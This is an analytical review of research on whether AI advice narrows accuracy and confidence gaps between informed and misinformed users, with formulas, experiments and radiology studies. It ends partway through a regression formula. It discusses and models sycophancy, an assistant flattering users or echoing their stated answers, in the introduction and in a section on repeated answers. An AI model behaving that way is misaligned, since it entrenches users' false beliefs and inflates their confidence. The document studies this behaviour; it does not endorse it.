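# Does AI assistance widen or narrow the gap between informed and misinformed users?

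## What it means for a gap between users to widen or narrow

An AI assistant, broadly defined, is any AI system that gives a person advice, answers or drafts, such as a chatbot or a classifier that marks suspicious patches on medical images. Users differ in ability and in what they already believe, and researchers in medicine, economics, political science and computer science have been studying whether AI assistance makes them more alike. Some expect weak performers to catch up. Others worry about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users, agree with their stated views or select evidence that supports those views. These researchers expect people who start out wrong to become more confident in their mistaken beliefs. The two groups often mean different gaps, so the definitions need care.

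Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether a homemade cloth mask blocks airborne viruses as well as a surgical mask does. One believes, correctly, that the surgical mask works better, and the other is sure there is no difference. If both end up favouring the surgical mask, the gap between them has closed. If neither changes their mind but both become more confident, they still disagree about masks as much as before, but the second person is now more certain of a false belief, which is surely worse. If the chatbot is wrong and talks the first person out of a correct belief, the two then agree on something false, which is not a success.

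### Skill, belief and outlook

*Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes misinformed people from uninformed ones. An uninformed person holds no firm belief on a matter, a misinformed person firmly holds a false one, and an informed person holds a correct one. By these definitions, someone who is firmly wrong about masks is misinformed rather than a novice. In a telephone survey of Illinois residents, the researchers asked one group six questions about welfare and how confident they were in each answer. Of those who correctly put the share of American families on welfare at 7%, 47% were very or fairly confident, compared with 74% of those who put it at 25%. On the whole, the people furthest from the truth were the most certain of their answers, though this pattern did not hold for the question about welfare's share of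 the federal budget.

Being misinformed is different from lacking skill. A trainee who cannot read a scan is unskilled and, on that scan, uninformed. A misinformed person may be experienced and attentive. *Decomposing political knowledge*, a survey study that measured confidence separately from correctness, found misinformed and well-informed citizens equally engaged in politics. Without the question about confidence, researchers cannot distinguish a guess, right or wrong, from a firm belief.

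Even with that question, people may hold their false beliefs less firmly than their answers suggest. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, put the same questions to the same people twice. Those who had claimed 100% certainty in a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had been equally certain of a wrong answer dropped to about 0.75. Graham's explanation is that many in the second group were making "miseducated" guesses, reasoning on the spot from half-relevant things they remembered and feeling sure for the moment. So the "misinformed users" in an experiment probably include both people who have held their false belief for years and people who formed it while answering and will give it up easily.

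A user's party or general outlook is a poor guide to whether they are right about a specific claim, so it is better to ask about the claim itself. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge specific claims true or false. In the sessions with two AI advisers, the mainstream group was right 64.2% of the time before any advice, and the sceptics 62.0%. The researchers had picked hard claims, and guessing would score 50%, so there was not much room for a difference. Still, someone who trusts masks in general could get the cloth mask question wrong. Roush and Sood (2022) found a similar pattern in politics. Across 187 knowledge questions from 47 surveys, the average gap between partisans was six and a half points, and it ran opposite to the expected direction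 about 30% of the time.

### What to measure

The most common measure is the accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct answers between two groups of users. For example, a strong group might have an unaided accuracy (how often they are right without the assistant) of 80%, and a weak group 50%. The following three examples show how an assistant might change their accuracy.

| | Strong group | Weak group | Accuracy gap |
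|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Levelling up | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Levelling down | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Both gain, the strong more | 95% | 55% | 40 points |

Levelling up and levelling down produce the same gap. In the levelling-down row, the weak group did not improve, and the gap halved only because the strong group got worse. The widest gap occurs in a case where both groups improved. The gap is therefore not much use without each group's accuracy.

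Whether a gap narrows also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the levelling-up row, the gap halves in percentage points, but the weak group still makes two and a half times as many errors as the strong one (50 against 20 in a hundred before, 25 against 10 after). Someone who cares about errors could fairly say that the gap has not narrowed.

An odder problem arises when the groups are informed and misinformed users of a single question. All the informed users start with the right answer and all the misinformed users start with a wrong one, so the gap begins at 100 points and cannot widen. If 30% of the misinformed users then move to the right answer and 20% of the informed users move to a wrong one, the gap falls to 50 points, but 20 of the 50 points lost come from informed users becoming misinformed.

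Confidence needs its own measure. Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers should get about eight right, and someone who gets only six right is overconfident by 20 points. One way to score calibration answer by answer is the Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues use. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose both mask users begin 70% sure of their own answer and end 90% sure. The informed user's score improves from 0.09 to 0.01, while the misinformed user's worsens from 0.49 to 0.81. The gap in Brier scores doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, even though neither user has changed an answer and the accuracy gap is the same.

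In practice, accuracy can improve while calibration stays poor. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people an AI system to help with 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about three points better than a benchmark for people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The weakest performers normally overrate themselves most. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so strong and weak users misjudged themselves by more similar amounts. Overconfidence is not inevitable, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a final test and on average guessed too low, by 0.93 of an item in the group that had no AI and 0.53 in the group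 that had AI alone. The differences between the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Some decisions have no right answer, so accuracy can't be used to compare users. For these, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measures the polarisation of choices. Participants say which way they are leaning before they make a final decision, and polarisation is the difference between the average choices of those who leaned one way and those who leaned the other. One of the paper's 30 tasks is the dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to give to somebody else. If people leaning towards generosity give $50 on average and people leaning against it give $10, polarisation is $40. If a chat with an assistant moves those averages to $40 and $20, choices have converged and polarisation has fallen to $20.

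The same can happen where a right answer does exist. In a hypothetical probability puzzle, the answer is 50%, but half the participants say 30% and the other half say 70%. After advice, everyone says 30%. Polarisation has fallen from 40 points to zero, but everyone is still 20 points off. This is why Conlon and Schwardmann measure accuracy separately from polarisation in the tasks that allow it. They also measure confidence separately.

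All of these measures describe people while they are using the assistant, or just after. To measure their ability later, an experimenter has to take the assistant away and test them again. Suppose the strong and weak groups in the table levelled up to 90% and 75% with the assistant, then scored 80% and 45% working alone a month later. The gap would have gone from 30 points at the start to 15 with the assistant and 35 without it. Which of the last two matters more depends on whether people will have the assistant when they need to make a decision. The gap without it matters more for students facing an exam, because they will be working alone.

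### Counting changes of mind

In most experiments in this field, a participant answers a question, sees the assistant's advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice and found this sequence in 20 of them. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers rather than people who knew the domain, which limits what we can learn from the field about experts.

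The user's first answer, the assistant's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The changes that matter most for the gap are corrective switches, from a wrong answer to a right one after advice, and harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one after advice. Both usually happen when the user and the assistant disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two agree from the start, nobody can infer whether the user relied on the advice.

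Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets of yes-or-no judgements on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of those cases. In 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people switched in 20% of those cases. That works out to about seven corrective switches and between two and three harmful ones per hundred judgements. The AI helped on balance, but people kept their wrong answer in most of the cases where it could have corrected them.

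The comparison between 34% and 20% measures discrimination, a user's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A user with no discrimination would follow both kinds equally often, while a user with perfect discrimination would follow all of the correct advice and none of the incorrect. People in these datasets were much closer to having none, and they stuck to their first answer most of the time whether or not the AI was right. It is hard to say how much the study design encourages this. Participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, which few people do outside the laboratory, and committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it.

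The three-step sequence doesn't show what would have happened without the advice. People reconsider when asked twice. Graham's respondents who were 100% certain of a falsehood were only about 75% certain when asked again. If they had used a chatbot in between, a researcher might have credited it with the whole drop. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average when measured again. The remedy is a control group that gives a first and a final answer with no advice in between. Conlon and Schwardmann do something close to this. After people state their leaning, they are randomly assigned either to chat with an AI or to go straight to the final choice. The assistant's effect on the gap is then the final gap among those who had advice minus the final gap among those who did not. Only about five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis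 reviewed compared accuracy with and without advice.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis

The worry that information most helps the people who need it least is much older than chatbots. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, proposed that when the media report more news on a topic, people of higher social status learn it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. They used education as the indicator of status, and they did not expect less educated people to end up knowing less than before. They gave five reasons for the growing gap: better educated people read more easily, already know more about the topic, have more people to discuss it with, seek out and remember more news about it, and are the audience that newspapers write for.

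Their most striking evidence came from polls on whether humans would reach the moon. Among the college-educated, the share who believed it rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965. Among people with only a grade-school education, it reached 38%.

Tichenor and colleagues also looked at what happens to the gap when the news stops. In 1959, a week into a newspaper strike, college-educated people in the affected town averaged 4.51 correct answers on 11 current-affairs questions and high-school-educated people averaged 4.07, a difference of 0.44. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the scores were 5.46 and 4.38, a difference of 1.08. The gap was smaller in the town without a paper, but both groups there knew less, so this may be a case of levelling down. The researchers called this interpretation tentative because the towns differed in other ways and nobody had tested the residents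 before the strike.

Half a century of later work mostly supports the hypothesis. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, a meta-analysis of studies from 1966 to 2018, found that more media information widens the gap. Online media were among the sources that widened it most, while television left it roughly unchanged. They also found that education is associated with knowledge only on topics that are not politically contested, so the hypothesis may not apply to misinformed users.

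In *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025) combined surveys with records of what people in Switzerland and Germany read online at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Less educated people read less news, but they learned more than better educated people from the COVID-19 stories they did see. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from differences in who sees the information. That matters for assistants because two people who ask the same chatbot the same question have both seen the information.

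## Why the same advice given to everyone should narrow the gap

Suppose an assistant gives the same advice to two users who respond to it in the same way, but one is usually right and the other is often wrong. The weaker user has more wrong answers for the advice to correct and fewer right answers for it to spoil, so the advice should help that user more or harm them less. Algebra makes this argument exact and shows which assumptions it needs, some of which don't hold up in experiments.

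### Accuracy with advice

Berger and colleagues give a formula for how often a person is right after seeing advice on a question with two possible answers. They use it to compare ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements, but it works just as well for comparing two users:

accuracy with advice = p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)·a·H

Here p is the user's unaided accuracy and a is the assistant's accuracy. When advice contradicts the user's first answer, H is the share of correct advice they accept and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The first term covers questions that the user and the assistant both get right. The second covers questions where the user was right and rejected wrong advice. The third covers questions where the user was wrong and accepted correct advice. If both are wrong, they have picked the same wrong answer, so the user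 stays wrong. The formula assumes that users never change their answer when the assistant agrees with them.

In the ten pooled datasets, H was 34%, F was 20% and the AI was right 77% of the time. The acceptance rates H and F are partly inferred, because in four of the datasets the researchers compared people who saw advice with a separate group who did not. In the other six, the same people answered with and without advice, so the researchers could count the switches.

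Suppose a user gets 80 of 100 questions right unaided. At the pooled rates, the advice corrects about 5.2 of this user's mistakes and turns about 3.7 right answers into wrong ones, so the user ends at 81.6%. A user who starts at 60% has twice as many mistakes to correct. The advice corrects about 10.5 of them and turns about 2.8 right answers into wrong ones, so this user ends at 67.7%. The gap between the two shrinks from 20 points to about 13.8.

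The same thing happens from any starting point. Collecting the terms that contain p turns the formula into

accuracy with advice = aH + p × [1 − aH − (1 − a)F]

The first term, aH, is the same for both users, so subtracting one user's accuracy from the other's removes it and leaves the original gap times the expression in square brackets. With the pooled figures, this multiplier is about 0.69. It can't exceed 1, because aH and (1 − a)F can't be negative. It can't be negative, because aH + (1 − a)F is a weighted average of two shares, so it can't exceed 1. So if both users have the same a, H and F, advice can't widen the accuracy gap or put the weaker user ahead.

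The multiplier depends on how readily people defer to the advice, so even bad advice can narrow the gap. The table shows several cases for users who start at 80% and 60%, using the pooled figures except where the first column changes them.

| Case | Stronger user | Weaker user | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Pooled figures for both users | 81.6% | 67.7% | 13.8 points |
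| Both users accept all advice | 77% | 77% | 0 points |
| The assistant is right only 30% of the time | 70.8% | 55.7% | 15.2 points |
| The stronger user discriminates perfectly | 95.4% | 67.7% | 27.7 points |
| The weaker user ignores all advice | 81.6% | 60% | 21.6 points |
| The assistant echoes both users half the time | 80.8% | 63.9% | 16.9 points |
| The assistant always echoes both users | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

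An assistant that is right 30% of the time makes both users less accurate but still narrows the gap between them. If both users accept everything, the gap disappears, but the stronger user loses three percentage points of accuracy by deferring to a slightly less accurate assistant. The gap can therefore narrow because people defer more, whether or not they defer wisely.

The pooled figures also predict that advice will, on average, harm users whose unaided accuracy is above about 85%. A user who starts at 95% would drop to about 92%, because they have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. This prediction uses average rates, though, and very strong users may be better than average at spotting bad advice. When Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by unaided accuracy, even the top third did better with advice than without it.

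Besides giving advice on single questions, assistants do part of the work themselves. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) models this case by dividing each skill into deciding what to do and carrying it out. Programming, for example, involves both solving a problem and writing the code. In the model, a job succeeds if the total error stays below a threshold. If two workers are equally good at deciding, but one executes so badly that they nearly always fail while the other nearly always succeeds, a sufficiently capable AI system that takes over the execution for both removes almost the whole gap, because both then nearly always succeed. The proof assumes equal decision-making ability, and handing over the execution would not remove a difference in that ability.

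### Whether strong and weak users treat advice alike

The algebra used the same H and F for both users, but the gap can grow if the stronger user has much better discrimination. If the stronger user's discrimination is perfect (H = 1, F = 0) and the weaker user keeps the pooled rates, the stronger user reaches 95.4% and the gap grows from 20 points to about 27.7.

The stronger user has to be a fairly large amount better at judging advice to keep the gap from narrowing. If both users accept 20% of the wrong advice and the weaker one accepts 34% of the correct advice, the stronger one has to accept about 74% of the correct advice to keep the gap at 20 points. If the stronger user rejects all wrong advice, accepting about half of the correct advice is enough. A modest advantage in judging advice would slow the narrowing without reversing it.

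Berger and colleagues looked for such an advantage in the five studies that tested the same people on the same material with and without advice. They had thought that low performers might be more willing to take advice, since they have more to gain from it. But they found no systematic difference between high and low performers, either in telling good advice from bad or in general willingness to accept advice. Low performers did not seem to realise how much they needed the help. This lack of difference is roughly what the multiplier requires.

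In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21"), and could then revise their answer. If any probability on the correct side of 50% counts as right, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, more often than 98.4% of the participants working alone.

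So most people had good reason to defer to the AI, but in 78.6% of cases they gave exactly the same probability after the advice as before. Some of this was sensible, because the advice often agreed with what the person already thought. When participants were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, they changed their estimate by less than one percentage point on average, which fits the assumption that agreement changes little. But 32 of the 377 participants never changed an answer, even though they had been no more accurate than the others to begin with.

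The AI's contradictions had more effect on people with extreme beliefs than on those near the middle. Among contradicted participants who had given at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Among those who had given at least a 90% chance, it fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. Both averages stayed on the original side of 50%, which suggests that advice can take away much of a person's confidence in a wrong answer without changing the answer.

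Kovach and colleagues also compared the more and less accurate halves of their participants. Both halves moved toward the advice, moved furthest when it contradicted an extreme belief, and stopped moving once their own belief agreed with it clearly enough. After an "over 21" recommendation, the more accurate half stopped adjusting at beliefs above about 61% and the less accurate half above about 62%. After an "under 21" recommendation, the difference was somewhat larger, with cut-offs of 28% and 35%. The comparison measures how far beliefs move, so it doesn't give H and F for each half, but it shows no sign that the two halves use advice in very different ways.

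Confidence made more of a difference than ability. The researchers estimated a weight for each participant, where 0 means that contradictory advice has no effect and 1 means that the person moves all the way to the nearest belief they consider compatible with it. The average weight was 0.34. After the task, participants rated their confidence in their own first answers from 0 to 100, and the weight was about 0.06 lower for each extra 20 points of confidence. People who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight. But the half of participants who were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most humans ended up no more accurate than the other half.

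People's views of their own expertise may matter in a similar way. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI sometimes withheld its advice. When the advice came continuously, users who considered themselves expert accepted less and less of it, even though it was always appropriate. In the formula, their H fell over time. The effect on the gap depends on whether they really are experts. If they are, they improve less and the weaker users catch up faster. If they are instead confident but wrong, the people with the most to gain are turning down the help. In the table, a weaker user who ignores all advice stays at 60% while the stronger one improves slightly, and the gap widens to 21.6 points.

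### A measured multiplier

An earlier experiment with the same kind of photographs lets us compare the predicted multiplier with a measured one. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, recruited 732 people and gave 493 of them an AI system that estimated the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. The researchers measured ability on one set of photographs and the effect of the AI on another. This guards against regression to the mean, because an unlucky run on the first set doesn't make another more likely on the second.

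The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from a base of about 65.5%, and it helped weaker participants more. Without it, participants one standard deviation apart in ability differed by about 4.1 points in accuracy. With it, they differed by about 2.5 points, or 0.61 times as much. The estimated gap between participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles fell from 5.84 points to 3.86, a multiplier of 0.66. Both multipliers are close to the 0.69 that simple arithmetic gives from the pooled rates. Some of that closeness must be luck, since this AI gave percentages rather than a plain answer and the participants had their own H and F.

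The gap would have shrunk further if people had known their own ability better. Almost 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and the average overconfidence across the whole group was 10.6 points. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. The more confident participants did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, and the less confident did relatively worse where it was wrong. The low-ability participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. In a simulation where everybody's confidence matched their accuracy, Caplin and colleagues found that the AI reduced the spread to 2.30 points, a fall of about 61% instead of 34%. That result is extrapolated from correlations, and nobody in the experiment received calibration training.

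Professionals show a weaker version of the same pattern. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. They agreed with an expert panel about 90% of the time unaided, and AI added half a percentage point. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy gained more, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). When Martin compared radiologists who were equally well calibrated, the relationship doubled in size and became clear. Weak performers who do not know they are weak seem to miss some of the benefit, so the relationship between skill and benefit looks smaller when calibration is ignored.

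### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

The formula also treats the user's errors and the assistant's errors as independent. Multiplying p by a gives the share of questions that both get right only if the assistant is no more likely to be wrong where the user is wrong. Berger and colleagues state this as a simplification, and their own data depart from it somewhat. Their pooled figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time before advice, and that the person and the AI were both wrong on about 10% of judgements, compared with about 7% if their errors were independent. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people and the AI agreed on 62.5% of photographs, compared with about 56% if their judgements were independent, presumably because some faces mislead both people and the AI.

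When the assistant makes the same errors as a user, the two disagree less often, so the assistant corrects fewer of the user's mistakes. The problem is worse when the assistant shares the misconception that separates the two users. Suppose our users, who answer 80% and 60% of questions correctly, differ on only 20 questions out of a hundred, all of which involve a popular misconception that only the weaker user holds. They give identical answers to the other 80 questions, so the advice affects them equally there.

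If the assistant is right about those 20 questions, the weaker user accepts 34% of the corrections and gets 6.8 more answers right, which reduces the gap to 13.2 points. If the assistant repeats the misconception, it confirms the weaker user's mistakes and contradicts the stronger user, who accepts 20% of the wrong advice and loses four right answers. The gap falls to 16 points, but only because the stronger user has become partly misinformed.

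This example also shows why advice tends to bring users' answers closer together. When two people disagree on a question with two possible answers, the assistant has to agree with one and contradict the other. Only the person it contradicts has a reason to switch, and switching means adopting the other person's answer. At the pooled rates, the 100-point gap between informed and misinformed users on a single question falls to 66 points if the advice is correct and 80 if it is wrong.

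However, if errors are not independent, the gap can widen even when both users have the same H and F. Suppose the stronger user alone is right on 40 questions, the weaker user alone is right on 30, they agree on the remaining 30, and the assistant always gives the weaker user's answer. The assistant never contradicts the weaker user, whose score stays the same. It contradicts the stronger user on 70 questions and is right on 30 of them. The stronger user accepts 34% of the 30 correct contradictions, gaining 10.2 answers, and 20% of the 40 wrong ones, losing 8, so the gap grows from 10 points to 12.2. This pattern of errors is rather contrived, but it widens the gap for a general reason, which is that a user can only learn from an assistant that sometimes disagrees with them.

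### When the assistant repeats the user's answer

An assistant could also agree with users because they have told it what they think. This breaks the assumption that everybody gets equally accurate advice. Suppose the assistant repeats the user's first answer half the time, and otherwise gives its own, which is right 77% of the time. Its advice is then right 78.5% of the time for the user who starts at 80%, but only 68.5% for the user who starts at 60%, because the weaker user gives it more mistakes to repeat.

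The gap still narrows. Echoed answers change nothing, so the multiplier is 1 half the time and 0.69 the other half, for an average of about 0.85. The 20-point gap falls to 16.9 points instead of 13.8. If the assistant echoes both users every time, the multiplier is 1 and the accuracy gap stays at 20 points. Echoing therefore cannot widen the accuracy gap between two users if the assistant treats them alike, but it may leave both more confident.

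If the assistant always repeats the weaker user's answers but gives the stronger user its own, the weaker user stays at 60%, the stronger one reaches 81.6%, and the gap grows to 21.6 points. The gap would be the same if the weaker user ignored the advice. Such unequal echoing could happen if, for example, the weaker user states opinions firmly and the stronger one asks neutral questions. The arithmetic does not show how much real assistants favour the views users express.

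## Specialists and trainees reading medical images with AI

Many medical imaging studies test whether weaker users gain more from the same advice. In a typical study, several doctors read the same scans with and without an AI system that marks suspicious areas or estimates the chance of disease. Researchers compare sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the doctors catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly clear. Trainees and non-specialists usually improve more than specialists. But a study of 140 radiologists found no reliable link between a reader's skill and the benefit from AI, and showed how a common kind of analysis can produce a false link.

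### The gains for less experienced readers

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, pooled 17 studies of doctors looking for broken bones. With AI, the doctors' sensitivity rose from 73% to 87%, while their specificity barely changed. Sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points for junior doctors and by 10 for senior doctors, whom the researchers defined as board-certified specialists or doctors who had practised for more than five years.

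The difference between the two groups is less certain than these averages suggest. The 95% confidence intervals run from 14 to 28 points for the juniors and from −2 to 23 for the seniors. Zhang and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the intervals gives a p-value of about 0.13. They also found that juniors with AI were still less accurate than seniors with AI, after allowing for the type of scan. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) likewise concludes that AI narrows the gap between inexperienced and expert readers without closing it.

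Two reviews of cancer diagnosis report figures by experience level. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies and could compare experience levels in 13 of them. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, pooled ten studies.

| Review and group | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
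|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao: 10 or more years' experience | 77% | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| Zhao: 5 to 9 years | 63% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| Zhao: under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| Krakowski: dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Krakowski: residents | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Krakowski: non-dermatologists | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

In both reviews, the gap in sensitivity between the most and least experienced groups fell from about 15 points to 7 or 8. The gap in specificity shrank from 9 points to 6 in the skin cancer studies but grew from zero to 2 points in Zhao and colleagues' review.

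These subgroup results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. In Zhao and colleagues' review, the results for the three experience levels come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so the groups were partly looking for different cancers on different kinds of scan. Many studies had only one reader at a given level, so a result for "low experience" might describe a single doctor. In one of the larger studies, 18 readers looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays, and AI raised the sensitivity of doctors with under five years' experience to about the level of those with ten or more.

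In nine of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, doctors diagnosed each case without AI and then again with it. Some of the improvement could come from the second look, which might help trainees more because they have more mistakes to notice.

Sensitivity can also rise simply because doctors call more things suspicious. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% and expert dermatologists' from 84.2% to 86.3%. On that measure the generalists overtook the experts. But the generalists also raised more false alarms, as their specificity fell by 6.3%, while the experts' held steady or improved.

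Some studies find the opposite pattern. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38 studies of chest imaging. In several, only the junior readers clearly improved, but in a couple, only the more experienced ones did. In one of these exceptions, which involved finding small lumps in the lung on X-rays, the researchers suggested that the AI was better at pointing out lumps that readers had missed than at helping them dismiss false alarms, and false alarms were the more common problem among the less experienced. Less experienced readers may have more errors to correct, but they benefit only if the AI corrects the kind of error they make.

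### When the AI is wrong

The largest study in Krakowski and colleagues' review was *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). Its 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 primary care physicians. They classified images of pigmented skin lesions in batches of 28, first alone and then with support. The least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support, but faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts.

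In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much experience protects against wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

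| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the most and least experienced radiologists was under 3 points when the AI's suggestion was correct and almost 26 points when it was wrong. The average gap would therefore be about 9.5 points if 12 in 40 suggestions were wrong, but under 4 points if only one in 20 were. So a reliable AI system can make trainees and specialists look very similar even though the trainees are much worse at catching its mistakes.

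The researchers acknowledged, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. The very experienced radiologists might have done better on those 12 mammograms even without AI, so the results don't establish that inexperienced radiologists accept more wrong advice, which would give them a higher F in the advice formula. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice rather than how they work with a real product.

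A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did have its nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The AI wrongly flagged some of the scans as showing an aneurysm. Without AI, the inexperienced and very experienced groups each correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, the very experienced group still did so in 19, but the inexperienced group did so in only seven. The false alarms created this gap, but with only three readers in each group, one inexperienced reader who was easily swayed could account for much of it.

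Berger and colleagues found no such difference between stronger and weaker participants, perhaps because a specialist and a trainee differ more than the stronger and weaker members of an ordinary group do.

### Which radiologists benefit

Experience is only a rough guide to skill, so *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested skill itself, along with other possible predictors of who benefits from AI. The study used data from 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. For each chest X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. With AI, they also saw its probability for each finding. Of the radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, half with AI and half without. The other 33 each read 60 cases both with and without AI, with two weeks between sessions.

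The reference answer was the average estimate of five experienced chest radiologists. If they put the chance of pneumonia at 80% and a participating radiologist said 65%, the participant's error was 15 points. Yu and colleagues defined the benefit of AI as a participant's error without it minus their error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped. After adjusting for chance variation, individual benefits ranged from about −1.3 to 1.4 points. That range is fairly large given that participants' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

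Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit, whether tested separately or together in one model. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.070 points on average, less than the 0.091 points for those predicted to benefit less, though the difference was not statistically significant.

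Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it, either. Larger errors seemed to be related to larger gains for three of the 15 findings, but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running 15 tests. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

The AI's errors mattered much more. When its probability estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer, the radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by almost 17 points. Only 371 judgements fell in that category, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate one. Overestimates tended to do more harm than underestimates of the same size.

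This pattern varied across the 15 findings. More accurate AI predictions went with larger benefits for eight of them, but with smaller benefits for two. The AI's mistakes were also real rather than planted by the researchers. Images that an AI system misreads may be unusual in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bad advice.

### Regression to the mean

A simpler analysis of the same data would have shown weaker radiologists gaining more. The reason is regression to the mean.

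If 100 radiologists each have an 80% chance of reading any X-ray correctly and read ten X-rays alone, about 11 of them will get all ten right by luck, and about nine will get only six right. If they then read ten more with an AI system that has no effect, both groups will average eight, their true level. The AI will appear to have raised the low scorers' accuracy by 20 points, lowered the high scorers' by 20, and closed a 40-point gap, even though the two groups never differed in skill.

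The error comes from using the first score twice, once to decide who is weak and again as the baseline for measuring improvement. Bad luck on the first ten X-rays makes a reader look weak and also makes a later score look like progress. Split sampling avoids this by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. In the example, everyone would read ten more X-rays without AI. The readers who got six right the first time would average eight on this new set and eight with AI, so their measured benefit would correctly be zero.

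Yu and colleagues also give the general result. Let u be a radiologist's true error without AI, a their true error with it, and e the part of their measured unaided error that is due to luck. If researchers use the same cases for both purposes and fit a line predicting measured benefit from measured unaided error, the slope is

slope = [Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

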